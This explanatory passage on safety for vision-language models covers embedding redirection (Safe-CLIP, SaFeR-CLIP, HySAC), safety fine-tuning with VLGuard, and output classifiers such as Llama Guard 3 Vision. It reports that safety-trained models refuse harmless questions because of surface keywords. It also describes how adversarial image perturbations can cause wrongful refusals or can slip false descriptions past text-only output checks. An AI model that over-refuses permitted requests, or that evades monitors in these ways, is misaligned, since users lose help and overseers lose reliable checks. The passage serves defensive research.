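Robust encoders keep an attack from moving an image's embedding, but they don't stop a search engine from returning images that really are violent. Safe-CLIP, which Poppi and colleagues published in 2024, changes the embeddings of unsafe content. It was trained on about 165,000 sets of four items: a safe image and caption, and a corresponding unsafe image and caption. A language model generated the unsafe captions, and an image generator produced the unsafe images.

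In simplified form, the loss for one encoder has two parts:

L = [1 − cos(f(unsafe item), f₀(safe counterpart))] + [1 − cos(f(safe item), f₀(safe item))]

As in FARE, f₀ is the frozen original encoder. The first part moves unsafe items to where their safe counterparts were, and the second keeps safe items in place. The full method also has similar terms between images and texts. A violent prompt then tends to retrieve or generate a harmless picture. A developer can swap the new encoder into an existing generator or assistant, for the same reason as with FARE.

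Moving thousands of concepts disturbs those nearby, which lowers accuracy on ordinary tasks. *SaFeR-CLIP* (2025), by Yousaf and colleagues, attributes much of the damage to moving each unsafe item to a fixed counterpart that may be far away. Moving it to the closest safe alternative instead recovered up to eight percentage points of zero-shot accuracy compared with earlier methods.

A less obvious drawback is that an encoder that places violent content among harmless scenes can also no longer help a moderation filter recognise violence. HySAC, a 2025 successor from Safe-CLIP's developers, addresses this by keeping safe and unsafe content in separate regions of the embedding space, so that a system can still tell them apart and redirect a query only when necessary.

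All these methods train on ordinary images and texts, without searching for the worst perturbation. This kind of training is a defence against unsafe content, but on its own it gives no reason to expect protection from adversarial images, because the loss above does not prevent small pixel changes from moving an embedding.

### Safety training with images

An assistant can learn to refuse harmful requests that include images, the same way it learned to refuse harmful text. Zong and colleagues tried this in 2024 with VLGuard, a collection of about 3,000 images with harmful and harmless instructions. Fine-tuning on VLGuard's training set made early open assistants much safer and hardly affected their helpfulness in ordinary tests.

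Ordinary tests can miss when a model refuses too many harmless requests, because they contain few that resemble harmful ones. *Safety Mirage* (2025), by Yiwei Chen and co-authors, found that models trained this way had partly learned to refuse based on particular words in the question. They refused harmless questions that contained those words, and slightly rewording a harmful question could get them to answer it. A similar shortcut may explain why blank images made some commercial models refuse harmless questions more often.

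The evidence conflicts on whether this training needs images. Chakraborty and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on text alone cut the success rate of both text and image-based attacks to below 8%, while adding images brought no benefit and could take up to six times as much computation. But the newer models that Li and colleagues tested reliably refused openly harmful text and still missed many harmful scenes, so training on text alone doesn't seem to be enough when the harm appears only in the picture.

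Safety training can also make one kind of attack more effective. If a perturbation makes a harmless photograph look like a violent text to the assistant, a well-trained assistant will refuse to discuss it. That is the correct response to the input the model receives, but it wrongly denies the user help with a harmless photograph. Only a more robust encoder, or a second model that processes the picture differently, would correct this.

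### Checking the answer

An output check examines an assistant's text or a generator's image before the user sees it. A model that checks text can work without the input image, in which case a perturbation in that image can't affect it directly. It also doesn't need to be designed for a particular attack, because harmful instructions look much the same however someone obtained them.

In Meta's own tests, its 2024 safety classifier, Llama Guard 3 Vision, caught about 92% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 1.6% of safe ones. It did much worse when judging only the user's request and image, catching about 62% of unsafe requests and wrongly flagging 5.2% of safe ones. This is one reason to check outputs even when a system already checks inputs.

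If one answer in a thousand is unsafe, a false-alarm rate of 1.6% means that roughly 95% of flagged answers would be harmless. Out of a million answers, the check would catch about 920 of the 1,000 unsafe ones and flag about 16,000 safe ones. A stricter threshold for flagging would block fewer safe answers but let more unsafe ones through. The model also has 11 billion parameters, more than some of the assistants whose answers it might check, and it can't complete a check until the answer is finished.

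An output check can detect a dangerous answer but may miss a false one that looks ordinary. If a perturbation makes an assistant describe a street robbery as people waiting for a bus, the description contains nothing to flag. In the thermal-image experiment, a check on the text alone would also have confirmed the false alarm, because the descriptions did mention a crime. Catching such errors requires checking the image again, preferably with an unrelated encoder, since perturbations often fail to transfer from one encoder to another. This roughly doubles the work of processing each image, and a perturbation designed to fool both encoders may still succeed.
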